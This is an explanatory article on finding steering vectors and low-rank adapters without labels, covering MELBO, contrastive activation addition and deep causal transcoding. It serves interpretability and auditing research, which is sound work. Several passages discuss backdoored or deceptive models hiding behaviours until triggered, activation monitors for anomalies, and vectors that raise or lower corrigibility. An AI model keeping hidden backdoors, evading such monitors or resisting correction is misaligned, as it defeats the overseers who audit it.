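# Finding Low-Rank Adapters That Steer Language Models Without Labels

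## Adapters, steering vectors and the search without labels

A low-rank adapter is a small change to a neural network's weights that engineers add to a trained model without altering the original weights. In a language model, an adapter can change the tone or language of the answers, or how the model does arithmetic. Engineers usually make one by collecting examples of the behaviour they want and training on them. Since 2024, a small line of research has tried to find adapters, and simpler changes called steering vectors, without such examples. Researchers search for small changes to a model that have unusually large effects, hoping to find behaviours nobody thought to look for. Most of the published experiments concern steering vectors and only a few concern adapters, so it matters which one a given result concerns.

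### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The standard design is the transformer. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for every token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two further vectors at each position and adds them to the running one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update, here in slightly different symbols, as

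$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, a vector that someone inserts at layer 6 is still part of the sum at layer 10, unless a layer in between happens to write its opposite. The layers in between have also read it and computed something from it, and that knock-on effect is what makes steering possible.

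The attention part of a layer moves information between positions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a two-layer network that handles each position separately, as the review of the architecture in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms,

$$\text{mlp}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} h)$$

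The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, the function $\sigma$ acts on each number there, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. The entries of such matrices are the model's weights, which are the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, such as $h_\ell$ or the MLP's hidden layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which make up the output distribution.

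The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide.

### The low-rank adapter

A weight matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has 16,777,216 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the matrix $W$ and learn only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

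$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. At rank 2, $A$ and $B$ each have 8,192 entries in the 4,096 by 4,096 example, for a total of 16,384, or one for every 1,024 entries of the original matrix. An MLP's output matrix is usually larger. If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, as Hu and colleagues assume, the matrix has about 67 million entries and a rank-2 adapter for it has 40,960.

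It helps to follow an input $x$ through the formula:

$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

Each row of $A$ is a direction, and multiplying $x$ by $A$ measures how far $x$ points along each of the $r$ directions. Each column of $B$ is a direction too, and the adapter adds these columns to the output in proportion to the $r$ measurements. So a rank-2 adapter can add a lot at one token and nothing at the next, but whatever it adds lies in the fixed plane spanned by the two columns of $B$.

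Hu and colleagues hypothesized that low-rank adapters can be enough because the weight changes a model needs for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice, even though the full rank was 12,288. In those experiments they adapted attention matrices and froze the MLPs, so the finding may not hold for adapters placed on an MLP.

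Their training also used labels. Each task came as pairs of a context and a target text, such as an article and its summary, and training raised the probability of the target. But they point out that the low-rank form does not depend on this objective. Any differentiable quantity computed from the model could replace the target's probability, and the label-free methods use one that requires no labels.

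### Steering vectors and how labels produce them

A steering vector is a fixed vector $v$ that one adds to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. It is usually added to the residual stream at one layer, so that $h_\ell$ becomes $h_\ell + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that this should count as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and LoRA. The important difference here is that the vector adds the same thing wherever one applies it, while an adapter's contribution depends on its input.

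The labelled method that later work most often takes as its point of comparison is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They started with a behaviour and a set of two-option questions about it. One question, for the behaviour "corrigibility" (roughly, accepting correction from people), tells the model that its developers would like it to speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A consents and option B does not. The researchers ran the model on the question with the letter A appended, ran it again with B, and recorded the residual stream at the position of the letter each time. The two texts differ only in that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share. Averaging the difference over the whole set $\mathcal{D}$ gives the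 vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_-$ the opposite answer, and $a_L$ the activation at layer $L$. They steered the model by adding a multiple of $v$ at every token position after the user's prompt.

On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer matching the target behaviour over 50 held-out questions. For corrigibility, it was 0.57 with no vector, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. So even with good labels, not every behaviour yields a vector that works on every measure.

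The contrastive pairs contain the labels, because someone has to choose a concept such as corrigibility, write or find the questions, and mark which answer shows it. Ostermann and colleagues list "identifying a concept of interest" as the first step of activation steering in general. The post *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* calls searches that start this way "often confirmatory", since people who find an honesty vector were already looking for one. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that labels and contrastive prompts bias methods for finding concepts inside models towards features that are easy to annotate.

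### The problem of behaviours nobody has listed

These drawbacks matter little to someone who wants a politer chatbot, but they are serious for an auditor, who has to find out what a model might do and cannot write contrast pairs for a behaviour she has not thought of. Andrew Mack posed this problem in April 2024, in work mentored by Alex Turner at MATS, a research training programme. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) describe the task as finding changes to a model's internals that bring out systematically different behaviours on a given prompt, without anyone having to anticipate those behaviours. People then judge whether any of the behaviours is a problem. The title's initials, MELBO, became the name of the problem and often of their first method as well.

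A latent behaviour here is a consistent way of responding that the model can produce but does not show on the prompts at hand. Mack and Turner give two reasons to expect latent behaviours. The more speculative one is that a model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. An attacker might plant a backdoor by tampering with training data, or a deceptive model might keep one for itself. The more ordinary reason is that models are sensitive to wording, so testers who find no sign of a dangerous capability cannot tell from the test alone whether the model lacks it or they failed to find the right prompt.

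In a comment under the post, Mack explained why one would change a model's internals rather than search for a better prompt. If an adversarial prompt produces one piece of faulty code, the auditor has an odd string of tokens and no way to tell whether the fault reflects anything systematic. With an internal change, she can run the altered model on many other programming tasks and see whether the faults recur. Generalisation across prompts is therefore the first aim of a MELBO method, and it also tests whether a search has found a behaviour.

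Another aim is coverage: the changes should bring out many different behaviours, including ones that begin with tokens the unaltered model hardly ever chooses. The two aims partly conflict, because a single very robust change would not achieve coverage, and a large set of one-off oddities would achieve it without being robust.

Mack restated the problem in *Deep causal transcoding* in December 2024 and added a separate aim, that the search should reach beyond the training distribution. It should find directions that matter to the model's computation even if no available text activates them. An obvious example is a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the auditor's data.

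The remaining aim is anomaly detection. Before release, the auditor would train a large collection of these internal changes. During use, a monitor would compare the model's activations with the collection, and if it found a close match, people would go back and examine what that change does. Mack and Turner tested only generalisation and coverage, and left anomaly detection for future research. They also describe the advantages of working on the internals as promising but not guaranteed.

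### What "without labels" means

A search without labels has no target answers marking one continuation as correct, no contrastive pairs, and no named behaviour to aim for, whether given as a description, a score or a classifier. An unsupervised adapter is one trained under all three restrictions.

The restriction on contrastive pairs is the easiest to overlook. Mack and Turner mention contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction that tracks truth, and principal component analysis of activations. Both depend on carefully built contrastive data, and whoever builds the data has already chosen which concept to look for. People usually call these methods unsupervised anyway, because neither needs anyone to label the right answers.

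The search still depends on human choices. Researchers supply the prompts, though sometimes only one, and choose the layer where the change is made (the source layer), the size of the change, and often a later layer where its effect is measured (the target layer). The prompts in particular can reflect what the researcher intends to find. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* used prompts meant to draw the model away from its assistant manner, with settings such as drunk friends talking at three in the morning. No prompt came with a desired answer, so the search used no labels, but it would be odd to call the prompts neutral.

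People may also inspect and name the results afterwards. In the same post, the author had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, describe how each altered model's answers differed from the original's, and this step produced names such as "preachiness" and "empathy". Labelled test sets are also allowed, but only to measure what a finished adapter does.

The main alternative label-free approach is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained on a large collection of a model's activations. It learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Any of these directions can then serve as a steering vector. Training does not reward the network for keeping a direction that is never active in the collection, so *Deep causal transcoding* predicts that sparse autoencoders will do poorly at the out-of-distribution aim.

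### Two things to maximise

Without a target, the search has to maximize some other quantity, and the published methods fall into two groups depending on where they measure it.

One family of methods maximizes the change in internal activations. The search fixes the size of the change at the source layer and looks for the vector or adapter that moves the target layer's activations furthest from their normal state. Mack and Turner did this mainly with steering vectors, and reported preliminary results for adapters on the MLP output matrix of a single layer. Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* belongs to the same family. It presents a way to find vectors with less computation and compares it with MELBO and CAA on Qwen3-14B.

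The other family measures changes in the model's output. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trains rank-2 adapters to push the next-token probabilities away from those of the unaltered model, with an extra term to keep the text coherent. Despite the title, the author trains adapters first and then extracts vectors from them. The two families' measures can disagree, because a change can shift activations a long way in directions that hardly affect the next token.

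## Searching for large changes in later activations

The search that measures its results inside the model comes from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Mack and Turner began with a common guess that a transformer's early layers work out simple pieces of meaning, its middle layers assemble something like a plan, and its last layers turn the plan into particular tokens. If this is roughly right, a change at an early layer might produce a different plan, and later activations would differ before any new words appear.

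### The search step by step

For a steering vector, the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt unchanged and store the residual stream at the target layer.
2. Pick a random vector of a fixed length and add it to the residual stream at the source layer, the same vector at every token position.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again and measure how far the target-layer activations have moved from the stored ones.
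4. Compute the gradient of that distance, which is the direction in which a small adjustment to the vector would increase the distance fastest. Move the vector a little that way, then rescale it to its fixed length.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance stops growing, and keep the vector.
6. Start again from another random vector.

Researchers have the model generate text only after the search, with the finished vector in place, to see whether its behaviour has changed.

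The restarts matter because the distance has many peaks as a function of the vector, and gradient ascent usually climbs one near its starting point. Mack and Turner hoped that different peaks would correspond to different behaviours, and they often required each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. They used AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, because Adam itself could oscillate when the vector was long, and plain gradient ascent with momentum converged but was very noisy.

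### The objective for a steering vector

Written out, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $\theta$ is the steering vector, $n$ is the number of prompts (often one), and $I_i$ is the set of token positions included for prompt $i$. The target-layer activation at position $t$ is $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ with the steering vector applied, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the stored activation from the unaltered run. The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is Euclidean length, so the innermost expression is the size of the change at one token.

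The constraint $\|\theta\|_2=R$ fixes the vector's length, so the search can change only its direction. Without the constraint, the search could usually raise the score just by making the vector longer, until the model produced gibberish. Researchers set the scale $R$ by hand, and a poor choice gives either no visible effect or broken text.

By default, the search measures activation changes at every token position. In some experiments, Mack and Turner measured them at only the last few positions, such as those of the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat prompt.

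The exponent $p$ determines how the search weighs a change spread over many tokens against a change at one. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and compare two vectors of the same length $R$. The first moves the target activations by 3 at both tokens, and the second moves them by 4 at one token and not at all at the other. With $q=1$, the scores are:

| | Change at token 1 | Change at token 2 | Score with $p=2$ | Score with $p=4$ |
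|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out vector | 3 | 3 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 81 + 81 = 162 |
| Concentrated vector | 4 | 0 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 256 + 0 = 256 |

At $p=2$ the search prefers the spread-out vector, and at $p=4$ the concentrated one. In general, it prefers the concentrated vector if the change at its one token is more than $2^{1/p}$ times as large as the change the spread-out vector makes at each of the two tokens. That factor is 1.41 for $p=2$ and 1.19 for $p=4$. As $p$ grows, the factor approaches 1, and in the limit only the largest single change matters. Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4. Larger values tended to give vectors that either made no meaningful difference or made the model produce gibberish.

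The exponent $q$ is usually either 1 or equal to $p$. With a single prompt, it doesn't affect which vector is best, because taking a root doesn't change the order of the scores. For $p=q=4$, the scores above become 3.57 and 4. But $q$ does affect how easily the search gets started. A random vector typically causes only small changes downstream, say 0.1 at each token. With $p=4$ and $q=1$, raising these changes to the fourth power gives a score of 0.0002 and a slope close to zero. Setting $q=4$ takes the fourth root of the score, which gives the optimiser a usable slope.

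With several prompts, $q$ also affects which vector scores highest. Suppose $p=2$ and one vector causes a total change of 5 on one prompt and 0 on another, while a second vector causes a total change of 3 on each. The first vector scores higher when $q=1$ (25 against 18), but the second scores higher when $q=2$ (6 against 5). Setting $q$ equal to $p$ therefore favors vectors that cause changes on more than one prompt.

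For a very short vector, the objective is much simpler because the change at the target layer is close to $J\theta$. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, describes how small changes at the source layer affect the target layer. With $p=2$ and $q=1$, the best direction is the one that $J$ stretches most, its top right singular vector, which standard linear algebra can find without gradient ascent. Mack tried the leading directions of this approximation on one prompt with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and saw nothing interesting at any vector length, which suggested to him that the full search was necessary. Ayyub and Strand have since built their method, which takes less compute, on the same approximation. *Power Steering* reports that it needs about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, and that its vectors performed about as well as those from the full search on a test of corrigibility in Qwen3-14B.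 The nonlinear part of the objective may therefore add little, at least for some behaviours.

### The objective for an adapter

Mack and Turner thought that some latent behaviours probably need different additions at different tokens, and that the activations might already contain the information about which addition to make where. They therefore also trained low-rank adapters on the output matrix of the MLP at the source layer. In the notation used for adapters above, the altered matrix is

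$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + R\,BA$$

If the MLP's hidden layer has $d_{\text{hidden}}$ numbers and the residual stream has $d_{\text{model}}$, then $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{hidden}}$ and $B$ is $d_{\text{model}} \times r$. The search maximises the same quantity as before, now over the two matrices:

$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(A,B)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/q}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A_j\|_2=\|B_j\|_2=1,\quad j=1,\dots,r$$

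where $A_j$ is the $j$-th row of $A$ and $B_j$ the $j$-th column of $B$. Everything else in the procedure is unchanged: the same stored activations, the same second run, the same ascent from a random start.

The constraint does less here than it does for a vector. If $m_t$ is the MLP's hidden layer at token $t$, the adapter adds

$$R\sum_{j=1}^{r}(A_j\cdot m_t)\,B_j$$

to the residual stream. Fixing the lengths of $A_j$ and $B_j$ does not fix the length of this sum, which still depends on $m_t$. A given value of $R$ therefore means something different for an adapter than for a vector. Mack and Turner also tried limiting the overall size of each matrix (its Frobenius norm) or its largest singular value. Their impression from the first experiments was that the constraint above gave the most interesting adapters, and they left a proper comparison to later work.

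### Whether a large effect picks out a meaningful direction

Neither objective is defined in terms of behaviour, so it is not obvious why the search should find changes in it. Before starting, Mack worried that small changes would do nothing and large ones would only produce gibberish. For most of the examples he tried, there was a range in between where the text was fluent and clearly different. Random vectors did not seem to have such a range. At the lengths where learned vectors had interesting effects, random ones mostly gave uninteresting rewordings of the usual answer, if they changed it at all.

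Mack hypothesizes that trained networks damp most disturbances. High-dimensional geometry explains why they would damp a random vector. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with typically only about 1/64 of its length along that direction. If the later layers respond strongly to a limited set of directions, a random vector has little of its length along any of them, and a vector of the same length with a big effect must have much more along some of them.

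This leads to the principle that "high-impact features are structurally important". A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents something the model uses in its computations. The argument is that if a direction has an unusually large downstream effect for its length, later computations must be using it, so it is important to how the model works even if no ordinary text activates it. Mack presents this as an intuition for why the method might work and did not test it extensively. As one test, he proposes checking whether the method works better on networks trained with more noise in their activations.

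There are two claims here. The first, which has better evidence, is that large effects reveal directions to which the model is especially sensitive. The second is that each of those directions produces a recognisable and consistent behaviour.

Some evidence about which directions models are sensitive to comes from work on sparse autoencoders. If features are directions, then the difference between two real activations is a combination of features, and a model should be more sensitive to it than to a random direction. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) tested this with gradients and found that models were significantly more sensitive to such differences from layer 3 onward, even compared with random directions that matched the statistics of real activations. These comparisons depend on the baseline, however. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) pointed out that earlier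 work had moved each activation towards another real activation. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so the move partly erases the original, which alone makes the effect larger.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a test that included vectors from Mack and Turner's search. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Then they did the same for mixtures of two directions. If the model responds only to the overall size of a push, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each direction alone, then a mixture crosses the threshold as easily as a pure direction. If the model treats the pure directions as special, the mixture has to go further. An exponent summarises the result,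 with 2 meaning no special treatment and higher values meaning more of it. (The paper calls this exponent $p$, but it is unrelated to the $p$ in the search objective.)

The mean exponent was 2.21 for the searched vectors, 2.42 for vectors from contrastive prompts and 2.28 for sparse autoencoder directions. It was 2.03 for both random directions and the principal components of the activations. The searched vectors therefore differ only slightly from random ones. The 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 2.01 to 2.42, and at an exponent of 2.21, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 3% further than either one alone. The result may also be partly circular, because gradient ascent already selects directions that have more effect than their neighbours. The contrastive vectors avoid that problem, since nobody chose them for their effect size, and their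 result held in six models.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for directions with a high exponent. Some of the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features, so they concluded that a high exponent seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature. They add that even a direction that steers a model in an interpretable way need not be one of the model's own features.

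*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had already found something similar when it compared a vector for anger with a random vector of equal length in GPT-2-XL. The random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, yet it did not seem to alter the character of the text. This somewhat complicates the damping explanation, since the random vector's effect clearly reached the output.

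*Many Are My Names* (2026) has a more systematic control, with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled like real sparse autoencoder features. Respectively, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions had enough effect to pass the study's threshold. But of those that passed, 69%, 77% and 85% had no distinct effect that recurred across prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. *Power Steering* reports a similar result for directions chosen because the model was sensitive to them. A large shift in the output probabilities sometimes meant only a change of formatting, or one nonsense token followed by the usual answer.

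So searching for large changes is a reasonable way to decide where to look. A large effect shows that the model is sensitive to a direction. Researchers have to check separately whether the direction has a meaning, by applying it to prompts that the search did not use and seeing whether the same behaviour appears again.

### The Portuguese adapter

The one adapter that *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes in detail went through a check of this kind, on a small scale. Mack trained adapters on Qwen-1.8B, a base model (one without chat training), using a single arithmetic question with no worked example: if a=8+2 and b=9+1, what is a*b? One of the adapters made the model answer with an explanation in Portuguese. The question contained no Portuguese, and the objective rewarded only distance at the target layer. Mack then gave the adapted model other questions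 of the same form, and it answered those in Portuguese too. The post shows four completions:

| Question | Correct answer | What the adapted model did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=8+2, b=9+1 (training prompt) | 100 | Added 8 and 9 | 17 |
| a=1+2, b=5+3 | 24 | Applied the formula (a+b)(a−b) to 1 and 5 | −24 |
| a=3+3, b=9+1 | 60 | Described the product as 3+9, then wrote 6×2 | 12 |
| a=2+8, b=8+3 | 110 | Added 2 and 8 | 10 |

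The language and the habit of explaining carried over, but the arithmetic was wrong every time. Mack emphasises that the errors changed with the numbers in the question. However, in all four completions the model uses only the first number of each sum, as if a were 8 instead of 8+2, and in three it explains multiplication as addition. The adapter might cause these errors, or a small model from that period might make them anyway. The post doesn't include the unaltered model's answers to these questions. On a version of the task that began with a worked example, the unaltered model got 11% right, so it was already poor at arithmetic. The text also omits the adapter's rank, scale and layers.

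Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters did not generalise as coherently as steering vectors. His best vector, trained on the prompt with the worked example, made the same model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on new numbers from 11% to 63%. The adapter and vector runs used different prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison.

He did not find the difference very surprising, because an adapter is more expressive. In a model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and an MLP hidden layer four times that, a vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers and even a rank-1 adapter has 20,480. When the search uses only one prompt, it can also tailor the adapter's additions to the tokens in that prompt, because the objective doesn't penalise the adapter for behaving differently on other prompts. A vector can only work by making the same addition at every token of every prompt.

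This freedom also makes an adapter harder to interpret. Mack and Turner admit that "feature" is a loose term here, since an adapter can contribute a different direction at each position. They suggest training on more varied prompts and penalising adapters that act at many tokens, which would leave fewer directions to interpret. Neither had been tried in depth at the time. The later adapters in *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* are trained with an objective on the model's output instead, so they do not show whether this activation-based search would produce more coherent adapters with more data.

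## Causal importance and tensor decomposition

The search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* scores a steering vector by how far it moves the target layer's activations, regardless of direction. In December 2024 Mack, again with Turner as his mentor, published a second method that also uses the direction. This method, *deep causal transcoding*, fits a small neural network to the effect that changes at the source layer have on the target layer, then uses the network's weights as steering vectors. All of this work concerns vectors, but it matters for adapters because it is the most developed attempt to explain why a search for large effects should find separate, meaningful directions.

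### The response map

The small network has to imitate the response map, which takes a steering vector $\theta$ and returns the average change at the target layer:

$$\Delta(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,t}\,\big[Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big]$$

As before, $Z_{i,t}$ is the target-layer activation at token $t$ of prompt $i$. $\Delta(\theta)$ is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. To separate direction from length, let $\theta$ have length 1 and define $\Delta_R(\theta)=\Delta(R\theta)$, where $R$ is the scale.

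This method averages the changes, whereas the earlier search took the length of the change at each token before summing. Suppose a vector moves one token's activation by 3 in some direction and another token's by 3 in the opposite direction. With $p=2$ and $q=1$, the earlier objective is 18 for this vector, but the average change is zero. Mack expects that keeping the changes on different prompts separate would give more diverse vectors that generalise slightly less well, but he had not compared the two approaches systematically.

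The method also depends on a guess about what happens between the two layers. Mack supposes that many behaviours run through a simple circuit with two steps. One component writes a summary into the residual stream, such as "backdoor trigger is present". Some layers later, another component measures how far the residual stream points along that summary direction and, if the value is high enough, writes an action such as "output backdoored behavior". If both steps fall between the source layer and the target layer, the circuit adds its own contribution to the response map, so that

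$$\Delta_R(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m^*} f_\ell\big(\langle v_\ell^*,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_\ell^*+\epsilon(\theta)$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product. Each $v_\ell^*$ is an input direction, $u_\ell^*$ is the output direction it produces, and $f_\ell$ is the gate between them. Each pair of input and output directions is a factor. The remainder $\epsilon$ is everything the layers do that does not fit this pattern.

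This guess replaces the earlier principle that high-impact features are structurally important. It is stronger because the direction of the downstream change is now supposed to be meaningful too. Mack concedes that $\epsilon$ may not be small. Deep networks presumably work well because they do some computations that no shallow circuit can do.

### Derivative tensors

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point. For the response map at $\theta=0$ it reads

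$$\Delta_R(\theta)=R\,T^{(1)}(\theta)+\frac{R^2}{2}\,T^{(2)}(\theta,\theta)+\frac{R^3}{6}\,T^{(3)}(\theta,\theta,\theta)+\dots$$

with no constant term, because adding no vector causes no change. The object $T^{(k)}$ holds all the $k$-th derivatives in an array with $k+1$ indices, one for the output coordinate and $k$ for input coordinates. An array with any number of indices is a tensor. $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian $J$, an ordinary matrix, and $T^{(2)}$ is the Hessian. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries and the Hessian about 68.7 billion. Nobody has to write the Hessian out, though, since automatic differentiation can compute its product with chosen vectors directly.

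If the response map has the shallow form above and no remainder, these arrays have a simple structure:

$$R^k\,T^{(k)}=\sum_{\ell} f_\ell^{(k)}(0)\;u_\ell^*\otimes \underbrace{v_\ell^*\otimes\dots\otimes v_\ell^*}_{k\text{ times}}$$

For $k=2$, the term $u\otimes v\otimes v$ is the array whose entry at position $(i,j,l)$ is $u_i v_j v_l$. Arrays of this kind have rank one. The same directions appear at every order and only their weights differ, so splitting a derivative tensor into rank-one pieces recovers the directions, provided there is only one way to split it. Whether the split is unique is the question of identifiability, and the answer is different for matrices and for tensors with three or more indices.

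### Fitting a shallow network

A deep causal transcoder, or DCT, is a network with one hidden layer that has the same form as the hypothesised circuits:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma\big(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_\ell$$

The directions $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ have length 1, and $\alpha_\ell\ge 0$ is the strength of factor $\ell$. "Deep" refers to the slice of the transformer that the network imitates, which is about ten layers in most of Mack's experiments.

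The obvious way to train it would be to try many random vectors and fit the responses. But a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every $v_\ell$, so almost every sample would leave all the hidden units close to zero. Mack matches derivatives instead:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^k\,T^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

where $\hat T^{(k)}$ holds the derivatives of the small network and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The choice of $\sigma$ decides which orders matter, because the network's $k$-th derivative tensor contains the $k$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at zero:

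| Activation function $\sigma(x)$ | Derivatives at zero | What the network fits |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Only the first is non-zero | The Jacobian |
| $x^2$ | Only the second is non-zero | The Hessian |
| $e^x-1$ | All equal 1 | Every order, with the same directions and strengths |

### The linear case and its ambiguity

When $\sigma(x)=x$, the fit reduces to writing the Jacobian as a sum of terms $\alpha_\ell u_\ell v_\ell^{\mathsf T}$. Standard software can do this with the singular value decomposition (SVD). The right singular vectors are the input directions, the left singular vectors are the output directions, and the singular values are the strengths. (The post's Algorithm 1 swaps the labels of the two sets.) Changing $R$ only rescales the strengths. *Power Steering* uses the same singular vectors.

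The trouble is that an SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's own directions are perpendicular. A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let the true input directions be $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with the output directions equal to the input directions and both strengths equal to 1. The two directions are about 53 degrees apart. The Jacobian is

$$v_1v_1^{\mathsf T}+v_2v_2^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

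Its SVD gives $(0.894,\,0.447)$ with strength 1.6 and $(0.447,\,-0.894)$ with strength 0.4. Up to length, these are $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, so neither is a true direction. Both this pair and the true pair, $v_1$ and $v_2$, reproduce the matrix exactly, so no amount of data on the Jacobian could tell them apart.

The SVD recovers the true directions if they are perpendicular and their strengths all differ. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* that if two directions have equal strengths, they become ambiguous again, because any rotation of them within their plane gives the same matrix. When the strengths are well separated, a little noise moves the singular vectors only slightly, which is the linear method's main theoretical attraction.

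Requiring feature directions to be perpendicular also limits the number of features, since a 4,096-dimensional space can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. According to theories of superposition, networks use many more feature directions than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap somewhat.

Earlier work that used Jacobians to look for features in language models had modest success. *Deep causal transcoding* notes that this work took Jacobians across a shallow slice of the network. One of the researchers replied in the comments that they had also tried Jacobians from every layer to the final one, which "didn't change the results much". So a deeper slice may not substantially improve the linear method, which fits Mack's view that the method lacks higher-order information.

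### The quadratic case and why a third index helps

With $\sigma(x)=x^2$, the network fits the Hessian as a sum of terms $\alpha_\ell\,u_\ell\otimes v_\ell\otimes v_\ell$ (with a constant factor of 2 absorbed into $\alpha_\ell$), which is called a CP decomposition. Sharan and Valiant (2017), in *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares*, describe the uniqueness of this decomposition under mild conditions as the key property of tensors. For example, the decomposition is unique if the directions in each set are linearly independent, even if they are not perpendicular.

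The same two directions show the difference. The third-order tensor is now

$$T=v_1\otimes v_1\otimes v_1+v_2\otimes v_2\otimes v_2$$

and its squared entries sum to $1+1+2\times0.6^3=2.432$. The true pair reproduces it with no error. To see how the SVD pair does, take the best strength for each of its directions $w$. Because the two are perpendicular, that strength is $\langle v_1,w\rangle^3+\langle v_2,w\rangle^3$. The direction $(0.894,\,0.447)$ has a dot product of 0.894 with both true directions, which gives a strength of 1.431. The other has dot products of 0.447 and −0.447, whose cubes cancel, so its best strength is zero. The pair leaves an error of $2.432-1.431^2=0.384$, about 16% of the total.

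| Pair of directions | Error on the matrix | Error on the third-order tensor |
|---|---|---|
| True: $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0 | 0 |
| From the SVD: $(0.894,\,0.447)$ and $(0.447,\,-0.894)$ | 0 | 0.384 of 2.432 |

So the curvature of the response map contains information about overlapping directions that its slope lacks. But finding the decomposition is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

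Practitioners mostly use alternating least squares (ALS). It keeps three sets of directions, one for each index of the tensor, and updates them in turn, solving an ordinary least-squares problem for one set while holding the other two fixed. When Mack tried ALS on a transformer's Hessian, it often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions. Sharan and Valiant had described the cause. If a few factors are much stronger than the rest, several estimates converge on the same strong factor, leaving none for the weak ones.

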